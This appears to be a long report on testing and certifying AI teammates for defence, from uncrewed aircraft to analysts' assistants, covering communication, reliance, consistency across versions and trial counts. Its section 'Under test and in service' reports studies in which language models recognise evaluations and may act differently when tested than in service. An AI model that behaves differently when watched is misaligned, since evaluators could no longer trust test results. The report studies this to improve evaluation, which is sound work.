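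The second option is to let the system remember its partners only within fixed limits. The list of capabilities from Tisnikar and colleagues shows what such a limit could look like, although it was not designed for certification. Ten yes/no entries have only 1,024 combinations, and testers could run a simulated aircraft with each one. Twenty entries have more than a million, so testers would have to use a sample. The limits should also exclude certain information from the system's memory, such as an analyst's preferred theory.

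Continued training changes the model itself and is the hardest of the three to certify. An update that helps with one pilot can make the aircraft perform worse with another. Adapting to one person this way is also slow. Wang, Chuang and colleagues note that retraining for a new partner often takes thousands or even millions of recorded interactions, far more than one pilot could supply. A developer would probably have to pool data from many pilots, so one pilot's aircraft could suddenly behave differently because of other pilots' flights.

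For most defence uses, the second option looks like the best compromise. A developer could still collect data and use it to train a separate copy, which testers would examine as a new software version before anyone flew with it.

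## Testing communication between people and the AI system

An uncrewed aircraft can adapt well to its pilot and still fail a mission because the pilot learns too late that the aircraft's radar has stopped working. Tests of communication have to cover the timing and content of messages, and whether people judge correctly when to believe the AI system.

### What each side needs to know

An AI teammate has to report its status, its next planned action, its confidence, and when it is likely to fail. An aircraft might report that it has 40 minutes of fuel, that it will turn north at the river, that a radar contact has a 60% chance of being a missile battery, and that it will be unable to identify targets once it enters cloud. It also has to receive orders, acknowledge them, and change its plan when priorities change.

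*Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of military experts about requirements like these. The researchers' company, Sonalysts, was planning a simulated environment for research on human-AI teams. It invited 13 of its own employees with military backgrounds and experience of command and control, and 12 completed the survey, rating statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

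| An AI teammate must be able to | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Tell teammates about progress and changes | 4.67 |
| Accept guidance as conditions and priorities change | 4.50 |
| Acknowledge input from teammates | 4.25 |
| Monitor and report its own status accurately | 4.25 |
| Warn teammates not to rely on it where it is likely to fail | 4.25 |
| Follow a chain of command | 4.25 |
| Swap roles with people | 2.50 |

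The order of the first six means little, because the gap between 4.67 and 4.25 is a total of only five rating points across 12 people. The respondents also had little or no experience with autonomous systems, and none with anything advanced enough to count as a teammate. In a companion survey, also titled *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), eight researchers gave the second requirement an average rating of 4.25. The surveys provide a useful list of things to test, but weak evidence about which matter most.

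None of the statements in the table directly covers intentions or uncertainty, but some experts raised related points in their own words. Three said they would trust an AI teammate more if they understood how it reached decisions, and two wanted it to signal when a problem was outside its limits.

### Four tests for a pilot and an aircraft

The tests below are illustrations with invented numbers, and each suits a different kind of message.

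**Questions during a paused task** test whether the pilot knows the aircraft's status, intentions and uncertainty. Testers freeze a simulator at a moment the pilot can't predict, blank the displays and ask, for example, which aircraft has the least fuel, where it will be in 30 seconds and which target it is unsure about. They compare the answers with the simulator's records. If pilots get 90% of the questions about status right but only 55% of those about intentions, the display probably shows what the aircraft is doing but not what it will do next. Testers should pause rarely and vary the questions, because pilots soon learn what to memorise.

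**Time to detect a machine error** can be used to test how well the system's warnings work. Suppose an aircraft mistakes a decoy for its target, and the pilot has 15 seconds to stop the attack. Of 20 pilots tested, 14 notice in time, three notice too late and three never notice. An average detection time would leave out the three who never noticed, so the main result should be the share who noticed in time, here 70%. Testers should run the trial with and without the aircraft's warning to see how much it helps. They also need trials without any error, to identify pilots who cancel every attack.

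A corrected order tests whether the recipient acknowledges the correction and understands the changed priorities. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025) describe two US Army procedures that a tester could borrow. In a confirmation brief, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent. In a back brief, they explain in detail how they plan to carry out the mission.

Suppose a pilot tells an aircraft to search the northern valley without crossing the border, then corrects the order to the southern valley. If the aircraft replies "received", the pilot knows only that the message arrived. If it restates the whole order, the pilot can check that it has the right valley and has kept the border restriction. The aircraft's planned route shows whether it can turn the order into suitable actions. Testers should also compare the reply with the actual flight, because software can repeat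 an order correctly and then carry out the old one.

**Delayed or lost links** make all of this harder, and Madison and colleagues expect future command systems to face disrupted communications. Testers could repeat the other three trials with delays of two and ten seconds, then cut the link completely. During a delay, the display should show how old its information is, and the aircraft should not carry out an order that no longer makes sense. While the link is down, testers could ask the pilot to mark on a map where they think the aircraft is and what it is doing. When the link returns, the aircraft should report what it did and which orders it missed.

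### When more messages make things worse

The number of messages is a poor measure of communication. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), people with an AI partner sent more messages than people with a human partner, and a larger share of their messages concerned the task. By contrast, in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), which used a different task, teams that included an AI system communicated less than all-human teams, especially when the task was difficult. This may have contributed to their lower performance.

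Too little communication can do harm, but every message takes time. Suppose a pilot directs four aircraft, each aircraft sends six routine messages a minute, and each message takes three seconds to read. The pilot would need 72 seconds to read each minute's messages. Some will go unread, and these may include a warning that a radar has failed. With one message a minute from each aircraft, reading takes 12 seconds. Even then, each message interrupts the pilot's flying, and a long run of trivial alerts makes the pilot more likely to dismiss the next one.

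One expert who answered McCarthy and colleagues' survey also warned of information overload and called chat, email and paper a distraction in tactical operations. Another suggested measuring whether critical messages get lost among lesser ones. A tester could hide five critical messages among routine ones and gradually add routine traffic until pilots start to miss the critical ones. The tester should also score how well pilots fly their own fighters, since a pilot could catch every message by neglecting everything else. The results would help set how many aircraft a certificate allows one pilot to direct.

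### Calibration and appropriate reliance

A well-calibrated system, whose stated confidence matches how often it is right, may still give confidence figures that are not useful. Suppose an assistant is right in 80 of 100 cases and reports 80% confidence in every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures don't help the analyst find the 20 mistakes.

Calibration describes the system, while appropriate reliance describes what the person does with its output. The next table compares two users of that assistant.

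| | Accepts everything | Accepts selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted, out of 80 | 80 | 76 |
| Wrong outputs correctly overruled, out of 20 | 0 | 14 |
| Cases right in the end, out of 100 | 80 | 90 |

The second user still accepts 6 of the 20 wrong outputs, an over-reliance rate of 30%, and rejects 4 of the 80 correct ones, an under-reliance rate of 5%. A certificate needs both rates because users with the same total score can make very different errors. A third user who accepted 66 correct outputs and overruled 14 wrong ones would make 80 correct decisions, the same number as the user who accepts everything.

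The total can also rise when people accept more outputs but catch fewer mistakes. Correct outputs are four times as common as wrong ones here, so a small rise in the share of correct outputs people accept can outweigh a much larger fall in the share of mistakes they catch. An agency may not want that tradeoff if one missed mistake could start a crisis.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Ten measured over-reliance and under-reliance. Another ten used a stricter approach that takes account of the person's answer before they see the advice, to separate people whom the advice persuaded from people who already agreed with it.

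Suppose the second user's own first answers were right in 60 of the 80 cases that the assistant got right, and in 16 of the 20 that it got wrong. The user then switched to the assistant's answer in 16 of the 20 cases where only the assistant was right (80%), and kept their own answer in 14 of the 16 cases where only they were right (88%). Alone, the user would have been right in 76 cases and the assistant in 80, so the team did better than either.

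However, asking for a first answer can change the result. Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, asked airport screeners for an initial judgment because their earlier work had found that this increased accuracy. If an assistant will not ask for a first answer in service, testing it this way may therefore overstate performance. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review used novices, so their figures may not apply to trained analysts.

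Trust questionnaires are cheaper, but Raees and Papangelis argue that they do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the system more also followed its advice more (a correlation of 0.43) and used the underlying evidence less (−0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". An agency should be worried if its analysts' trust in an assistant rises while they open fewer of its sources.

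### Do explanations help people find mistakes?

An explanation should help a person notice when the reasoning behind an output is poor. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this with 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. An AI system gave them advice based on photographs and technical specifications, and was right 75% of the time. Some people saw only its overall advice. Others also saw a written explanation, one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the specifications, or all of these.

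| | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| With explanations | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Without separate verdicts | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| With separate verdicts | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations made people accept more correct advice but did not help them catch mistakes. People rejected wrong advice slightly less often, though this could easily be due to chance. The separate verdicts were worse, because people accepted more wrong advice as well as more correct advice. Overall accuracy still rose from 62% with neither feature to 67% with both, mainly because the advice was usually right. Accepting all of it would have scored 75%.

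Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the advice was equally accurate whether or not the two verdicts agreed. People still became more willing to accept the advice when they saw the verdicts agree, but seeing them disagree did not change their decisions. An intelligence analyst could make the same mistake by trusting two reports more because they match, when both came from one unreliable informant.

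*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with AI help and found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. This suggests that an assistant should point to the sentence in a report that supports its judgment, so that the analyst can check it.

Changing how people work may help more than giving them more information. In the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people relied on AI advice more appropriately when they got a second opinion or had to think about a case before they could accept the advice ("cognitive forcing"). Showing them the AI system's uncertainty had no effect. A certifier should therefore not give credit for an explanation or a confidence figure until a trial shows that users catch more mistakes with it, even if it would be useful as evidence after an incident.

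### A scorecard for intelligence work

The Multisource AI Scorecard Table applies the US intelligence agencies' standards for human analysts to AI systems. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) describes nine criteria, each scored from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent). The examples in this table are invented.

| Criterion | What the system should do | Example for the analyst's assistant |
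|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Describe the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methods | "This rests on one informant with a mixed record" |
| Uncertainty | Express and explain its uncertainty | "We have no images from after 3 May" |
| Distinguishing | Separate information from assumptions and judgments | Marks which sentences come from reports and which are inferences |
| Analysis of alternatives | Offer other explanations where they are plausible | "The troop movement may be an exercise" |
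| Customer relevance | Address the reader's needs and the implications | Says what the movement means for an embassy nearby |
| Logical argumentation | Reason clearly and without contradictions | Shows how the evidence leads to the conclusion |
| Consistency | Explain why a judgment has changed or stayed the same | "New images have lowered our estimate since last week" |
| Accuracy | Make accurate judgments and state them precisely | "An attack this month is unlikely", not "an attack is possible" |
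| Visualisation | Use visual information where it helps | Adds a map of the units' positions |

In one of Blasch and colleagues' examples, a system that summarises reports scores well on distinguishing because it says how many reports it used and links to them. It scores poorly on alternatives because it offers only one summary, even though the data are noisy and incomplete. A certifier should keep the nine scores separate, since a high total could hide a zero for sourcing.

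Salehi and colleagues' experiments cast doubt on the suggestion in *Certifiable Artificial Intelligence Through Data Fusion* (Blasch, Bin and Liu, 2021) that reasonably good ratings could indicate whether a system is fit for certification. They built two versions of a face-matching system, one designed to score well on the scorecard and one designed to score badly, and gave each to 73 airport screeners. The screeners rated the better version higher (26.5 out of 36, compared with 21.0) and trusted it more on one of two questionnaires. But they were only slightly more accurate with it (77% compared with 75%), a difference that could be due to chance, and they took longer over each decision (13.3 seconds compared with 11.3).

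The researchers then tested two versions of a text-summarising assistant with 23 intelligence analysts from the US Department of Homeland Security. The analysts had about an hour to find the cause of a terrorist threat in a fictional city and write a 250-word report. The version designed to score well again got much higher ratings, but its users' reports scored slightly lower, at 2.8 against 3.3. There is no sign that the better-rated assistant helped, though with so few analysts the result does not show that it did any harm. Evaluators can use the scorecard to confirm that an assistant provides its sources, but they need a trial to find out whether analysts open them and write better assessments as a result.

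### Conveying uncertainty to decision-makers

An analyst who understands an assistant's limits still has to explain them to a minister. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) studied this problem for CETaS in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, at the request of Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. They held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, mostly from the intelligence and assessment community. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials used made-up results from an AI system to respond to a fictional threat to an election.

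The officials examined the AI results much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect events than to establish causes, and wanted other sources to confirm its findings. Their technical knowledge varied widely. Those who knew most led the discussion, which left others out of parts of it, and one official did not feel confident enough to make a decision.

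Hughes and colleagues recommend a layered approach, in which the main assessment makes sense to a reader with no technical knowledge and details of the system's performance and limits are available on request. They also call for standard wording for AI-related uncertainty and guidance on when to mention AI. If AI played only a small part, describing it could overload readers or lead them to give the AI's contribution too much weight.

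British analysts already use a Probability Yardstick, which ties words such as "likely" to ranges of probability, and separately rate their confidence in a judgment. *Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards* (2019), a forerunner of the American scorecard, makes a similar distinction for AI output. An AI assistant might rate an attack as unlikely but give that judgment a low confidence rating because it is based on only two reports.

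Hughes and colleagues propose that analysts reduce a model's many technical measures to accuracy and historic consistency, then combine these into one "statistical confidence" rating. The rating would help analysts choose words to express probability and confidence. A single rating is easy to read, but a usually accurate model that has recently become erratic could receive the same rating as a consistently mediocre one. Officials might want to treat the two models differently, so the details behind the rating need to be easy to find.

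A certifier could test the wording by giving officials short assessments and asking what probability they think each one conveys and what they would do in response. If the analyst means 60% by "likely" and the officials take it to mean 85%, they may act too soon on a warning, even if the assistant that gave it is perfectly calibrated.

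## Testing consistency across runs, users and software versions

An analyst who has learned when to trust an assistant can use that knowledge only while the assistant's behaviour stays the same. A system can behave consistently across runs but change after an update or in service, so each kind of consistency needs to be measured separately.

| What changes | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The assistant drafts the same assessment five times | Share of cases with the same result in every run |
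| The wording or the user | Two analysts ask the same question in different words | Spread of scores between users, and share of cases with the same answer |
| The software version | The supplier replaces the language model | Backward compatibility: the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right |
| The setting | The assistant starts work on real reports | Difference in score between an obvious test and ordinary work |

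### Repeating the same case

Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so an assistant may draft two different assessments from the same reports. Developers can turn this randomness off in many models, but some variation remains. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) turned it off wherever they could and ran 15 models five times on each task from two benchmarks, one for general assistants that browse the web and handle files, and one for customer service. Results still varied, for reasons such as rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the servers.

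One measure of consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, averaged over all tasks. With five runs per task, a task that succeeds every time scores 1, one that succeeds four times scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. A task that fails every time also scores 1, so a certifier should read this figure alongside accuracy.

Consistency was low for all the models, and 24 months of new releases brought only small gains in overall reliability. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents tended to choose similar types of action in each run but in a different order, which could matter to a pilot who expects an aircraft to report before it turns. Rabanser and colleagues used one software set-up per benchmark, and other set-ups might give different results.

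Average scores hide much of this variation. In *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, five runs of the model GLM-5.1 gave an average score of 67 out of 100, with a standard deviation of less than one point. Yet only 15 of the 32 test cases passed every time, while one always failed and 16 switched between pass and fail. The researchers chose a mid-range model to expose variation, so the share that switched is probably higher than usual. In *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), ten models operated particle physics software, and 82.5% of model-task pairs had the same result in all five runs.

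*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that models differed widely in consistency. Across repeated runs of 50 tasks, results varied on 18% of tasks for GPT-Sol and 46% for Sonnet. On a larger set of 87 tasks, Sonnet passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time. A buyer who saw a single run could easily conclude that Sonnet reliably passes one of the other 12.

Running a model more times gives a better estimate of its average score. In *Business Arena* (2026), where agents trade in a simulated marketplace, 35.2% of the variation in scores came from differences between runs of the same model. The reliability of a score, meaning the share of its variation that reflects lasting differences between models, was 0.89 for an average of five runs and 0.94 for ten. These figures imply a reliability of about 0.63 for a single run.

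An average over ten runs helps a buyer choose between two assistants, but an analyst usually sees only one draft. Suppose two assistants are each right 90% of the time on a set of 100 cases. The first is always right on 90 cases and always wrong on the other ten, so analysts can learn which cases to check. The second has a 90% chance of being right each time it runs any case. It would get only about 59 of the 100 cases right on all five of five runs (0.9⁵ = 0.59), and analysts would have no pattern to learn. A scheme should therefore report the share of cases that pass every run, along with the number of runs, because more runs give a case more chances to fail.

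Testers also need to decide what counts as the same result. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) argues that evaluators of clinical agents should compare the medical orders the agents issue, not only whether the task succeeded. Two flights by an uncrewed aircraft could both find the target, one by following the agreed route and the other by crossing a neighbouring country's airspace.

### Rewording the request or changing the user

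Rabanser and colleagues also gave the models five rewordings of each instruction. They scored each model by dividing its accuracy on the rewordings by its accuracy on the original, and capped the score at 1. Most models handled simulated technical faults well, such as a tool that timed out, but their sensitivity to rewording differed widely.

This ratio can miss changes that cancel out. Suppose an assistant answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in both wordings, but rewording makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. The ratio is 1, although the assistant changed its answer to at least 20 questions. Testers should count the changed answers and compare them with how many change when they repeat the original wording. If six answers change on repetition, rewording accounts for roughly 14 of the 20.

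Differences between users need similar care. In another invented example, five analysts each ask an assistant the same 100 questions in their own words, and it answers 84, 83, 86, 61 and 82 correctly. The average is 79, but the assistant works much less well for the fourth analyst than for the others. To find out why, testers could have a colleague submit the fourth analyst's questions word for word. If the score stays near 61, the wording is the problem. If it rises, the assistant is probably responding to something it has stored about the user.

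*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines ambiguous instructions as a source of variation, along with randomness and changes in the agent's plan. An order to "watch the bridge" could mean filming it or guarding it. An aircraft that always assumed it meant filming would be consistent, but most pilots would prefer it to ask which was intended.

### What an update can break

An update can make a system more accurate but reduce the accuracy of the team using it. Suppose an assistant is right in 80 of 100 cases before an update and in 88 after it, but now gets 10 of the original 80 wrong.

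| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

Backward compatibility is 70/80, or 0.875. The new version makes 12 errors instead of 20, but 10 of the 12 are in cases where users had learned to trust the system.

The idea comes from Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. A shorter version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), describes a test of the effect on people. Online workers played a game in which an AI system called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. For each object, the worker could accept Marvin's answer or get a perfect answer but earn nothing. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer from Marvin and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one.

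Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a worker who accepted all of its answers would earn nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. They could not master the task itself, because the game assigned the correct labels at random.

After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group of workers, Marvin kept making errors on the same kind of object. A second group got a compatible update, after which Marvin made errors on only some of the objects it used to get wrong, such as small blue squares instead of all blue squares. A third group got an incompatible update, which introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right. Compatible updates improved the team's results, but the group with the incompatible update earned less than it would have with no update, even though Marvin had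 become more accurate.

Under the game's payments, an analyst in the example above who knows exactly where the old version fails accepts its answer in 80 cases, works out the other 20, and earns $3.20. If the analyst still accepts the answers in those same 80 cases after the update, 70 are right and ten are wrong. Earnings fall to $1.20, and the share of correct final decisions falls from 100% to 90%. The analyst can accept all 88 of the new version's right answers and earn $3.52 only after learning where it fails.

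The workers' results stabilised again after the disruption, but these workers learned the outcome of every decision immediately. An intelligence analyst may wait months to find out whether a judgment was right, or never find out, and so would probably take much longer to adjust.

### Why updates lose old abilities

Bansal and colleagues then checked whether ordinary training produces compatible updates. For three prediction tasks and two types of model, they trained a classifier on 200 examples and a replacement on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. Performance in this table is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

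| Prediction and type of model | Old performance | New performance | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Reoffending, neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk, logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Credit risk, neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital, logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Death in hospital, neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

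Every replacement performed better, yet each lost at least 24% of the cases that its predecessor got right. Training normally penalises all errors by the same rule and takes no account of which ones are new. Bansal and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss:

L_c = L + λD

Here L is the usual penalty for errors. D is the same penalty applied only to examples that the old version got right, and λ sets the weight of D. With λ = 1, an error on one of those examples counts double. Compatibility could rise at first with little loss of performance, but high compatibility required a larger loss.

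The score also treats all users alike, although an update that breaks the assistant's answers on shipping does no harm to an analyst who never trusted it on shipping. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the method to each user's history. The best version improved the tradeoff by 60.5% for the records representing one user and by 3.9% for those representing another.

### Updates to language models

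Later work has found the same problem in language models. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured how well models judge whether a document answers a query, a task similar to the search behind an analyst's assistant. With one set of instructions, GPT-5 mini got wrong 28.0% of the judgments that GPT-4o mini had got right, a compatibility score of 0.72. With another set, it got wrong 11.5%, a score of 0.885. A certifier therefore can't apply a supplier's compatibility score to an assistant with different standing instructions.

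Replacing a system's search component can cause problems, as replacing its model can. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines how a new search component can break the results of individual queries. An analyst would notice only that a familiar question now produced a worse answer.

Random variation complicates comparisons between software versions. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked two pairs of small open models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. The update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 raised average accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, but the new version did reliably worse on 10.3% of the questions and reliably better on 11.0%. Its accuracy fell in physics and rose in law, economics and psychology. The update from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 raised average accuracy by 2.8 points. The new version did worse on 12.7% of the questions, but chance could account for that many declines.

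For the Llama pair, Cacioli also compared the versions using a single run of each. This comparison missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were noise. A tester can allow for noise by running the old version twice and calculating its compatibility with itself. If the old assistant repeats only 77 of its 80 right answers, its score is 0.96, so about three of the ten answers lost in the worked example could be due to chance.

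*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tests ways to predict which answers an update will break, so that users could send those cases back to the old version. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and code, comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same text helped more often. No signal was best for every task and update. An agency that used this method would have to certify both versions and the rule that chooses between them.

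Training can also protect old abilities, but *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) warns that this may leave a model worse at newly added categories. That would be a problem for an air force that had just updated its aircraft's software to recognise a new missile battery. A simpler step is to tell users what has changed, but the supplier must first compare the versions case by case. A trial would still have to show that users change their habits in response.

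### Consistency in a system that adapts

An assistant that puts sources first for one analyst and competing explanations first for another would fail a simple test of consistency between users, even though it may be working as its developers intended. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that taking the same steps every time helps auditors but may be undesirable in open-ended creative work.

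Certification could require that the same history with a teammate leads to similar behaviour. Testers could record a month of an analyst's work with the assistant, load that record into two fresh copies, and give both the same new case. They could then load another analyst's history, or the first history into an updated version. The scores below, for 100 new cases, are invented.

| Comparison | Same layout | Same judgment |
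|---|---|---|
| Same history, same version, two runs | 96 | 95 |
| Two analysts' histories, same version | 41 | 94 |
| Same history, old and new versions | 90 | 82 |

The first row shows how much the assistant varies by chance. In the second row, the layout changes a great deal but the judgments change barely more than they do between runs, so the assistant has adapted its presentation without adopting either analyst's opinions. The update in the third row changes far more judgments, and testers would need to check whether the new judgments are better or worse.

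The scheme has to specify in advance which behaviour may vary depending on the teammate. An assistant might be allowed to change the layout, length and order of a draft, but not its conclusion or stated confidence. An aircraft might be allowed to change how often it reports and in how much detail, but not the minimum distance it keeps from the pilot's fighter.

Recorded histories don't capture how an analyst would react to each copy's drafts. In real work, those reactions could lead two copies that differ slightly on the first day to have very different histories a month later. Testers could check for this by pairing several copies with the same simulated analyst from the start and measuring whether they diverge.

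### Under test and in service

A system may also behave differently in use than in testing, for example because real reports are longer and messier than the test material. A language model may also detect that it is being tested and respond differently as a result.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured whether 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. The models can therefore recognise many tests when asked, but the study does not show that they do so unprompted or behave differently as a result.

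Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which only five of 25 models had a "compliance gap" of more than 1%. The gap is the difference in how often a model complies with requests in the experiment's two settings. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models that said they were under test behaved much as they otherwise would. It also reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

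A scheme could measure the gap between an assistant's performance in tests and in ordinary work by using each case twice, once in an obvious test and once among an analyst's usual requests. Suppose the assistant cites a source for 96 of 100 key judgments in the obvious test and for 87 in ordinary work. If the cases and instructions are the same and repeated runs differ by only two or three judgments, the test has overstated the assistant's performance in service. The agency would have to remove the planted cases before anyone passed them to a minister as real intelligence.

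In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute found that some recent models say during a test that they are being tested. Good behaviour in such a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour in service. The researchers also found that the models' reasons for believing that the people involved were simulated were often invalid, and they advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model gives such reasons.

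## From test results to a certificate

After the tests, an assessor has scores for the uncrewed aircraft but must still decide whether to certify it. That decision requires pass marks and enough independent trials to show that the aircraft meets them.

### Setting the pass marks

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that before testing begins, the authority should set the highest acceptable failure rate and the conditions in which the system must stay below it. They compare choosing the rate to setting a speed limit, because it depends on how much risk people will accept in return for the benefits. Setting the rate early stops an air force that badly wants an aircraft from choosing a rate the aircraft has already met.

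A teaming certificate needs a pass mark for each property. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) describes a framework in which assessors rate a design as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable in ten areas, including safety, human factors and accountability. The design is sent back if any area is rated unacceptable or too many are rated tolerable. If the evidence is too weak to choose between two ratings, the assessors record both and usually collect more data. The framework comes from aviation and excludes adaptive and generative AI, but its rule for combining ratings would work for any kind of system.

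The next table applies a similar rule to the uncrewed aircraft, with invented pass marks and results.

| Property | Minimum | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 70 out of 100 with the worst group of pilots | 74 | Pass |
| Partner adaptation | Within five points of the best achievable score by the third mission with a new pilot, and never below 60 | Reached on the third mission, with a lowest score of 63 | Pass |
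| Communication | 60% of pilots stop a mistaken attack in time | 14 of 20 pilots (70%) | More trials needed |
| Consistency | Same result in all five runs for 90% of cases | 93% | Pass |

Twenty pilots are too few to confirm the apparent pass on communication. With 95% confidence, the result shows only that at least 49% of such pilots would stop the attack in time. If the share who did so stayed at 70%, the testers would need about 80 pilots to show that the true share is above 60%.

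### Keeping safety out of the average

A high mission score should not make up for a safety failure. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tests control software for simulated robots and counts a run as failed if the robot misses its goal or breaks a safety limit. One program reached its goal in all 10,000 runs but broke the safety limit in 10.6% of them, so the program failed. The average of its success rates for reaching the goal and staying within the limit would have been nearly 95%.

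A single count of failures still treats a missed target and a near-collision as equally bad, so an aircraft also needs a separate, stricter limit for safety failures. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-step test of software that estimates shoppers' ages. The software must first flag every under-age person in the test set. The second step measures how many adults it lets through without a manual check. Aircraft also need a test of usefulness like this second step, because an aircraft that refused most of its orders could easily pass the safety test.

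Ivrissimtzis and colleagues adjust the software's threshold after seeing the results, and they acknowledge that this can make the software look more reliable than it is. A certifier should require the developer to finalise all such settings before the test.

### Comparing results with and without the AI system

A team can meet every minimum requirement and still do no better than it would without the AI system. Stroeve and colleagues address this with relative criteria, which compare a new design with the existing way of working.

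The comparison can also set the limits of a certificate. In a small example, Blasch and colleagues compared using visible images alone with using software that merges visible and infrared images. They suggested certifying the software for distances under 4 km.

The fairest comparison for the uncrewed aircraft is with whatever the squadron would otherwise send, perhaps a second crewed fighter. Suppose pairs of crewed fighters complete 82 of 100 missions, while fighters paired with an uncrewed aircraft complete 86 of 100, with different crews on every mission. The true success rate with the uncrewed aircraft could plausibly be anywhere from 6 points lower to 14 points higher than with a second crewed fighter, so the trials do not show an improvement.

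The results show that the new team is unlikely to be more than ten points worse. That might satisfy an air force whose main aim is to keep the second pilot out of danger. The authority should decide before the trials whether it requires an improvement or only a limit on how much worse the team may be.

### How many trials are enough?

If a system fails in a share p of its missions, the chance that it gets through N independent missions without a failure is (1 − p)^N. For a confidence level c, the testers need enough clean missions to bring that chance down to 1 − c:

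N = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

With 95% confidence, the formula gives these numbers, rounded up:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

An aircraft that fails in 5% of missions has a 4.8% chance of completing 59 in a row without a failure. N trials without a failure rule out a failure rate above approximately 3/N.

The number of trials a tester needs rises with each failure. GS and colleagues calculate that showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 306 with ten. The observed rate also has to be well below the limit. One of their programs failed in 4.64% of 10,000 runs at one noise level, but it did not pass because the upper bound on its true failure rate was 5.14%. It passed at seven of the nine noise levels, and a certificate could cover those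 seven.

GS and colleagues suggest adding trials as long as a pass remains possible. This saves effort, but with an ordinary confidence limit it can give a developer extra chances to pass by luck. Testers should either fix the number of trials in advance or use a wider limit that stays valid whenever they stop, as *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) does.

Tests that find no failures are weak evidence about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test in which a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts. This result is only about 1.3 times as likely if the model's harm rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%, so it does little to distinguish the two rates.

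Levy and Perl note that aviation allows flight-control functions a failure probability of one in a billion per hour. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion per run would take about three billion runs without a failure, according to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*. For failures this rare, an authority needs evidence other than test runs. For example, a developer could put a simple conventional program between the AI model and the controls to stop the aircraft crossing a boundary, and prove mathematically that this program works.

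### Why 300 missions may count as 81

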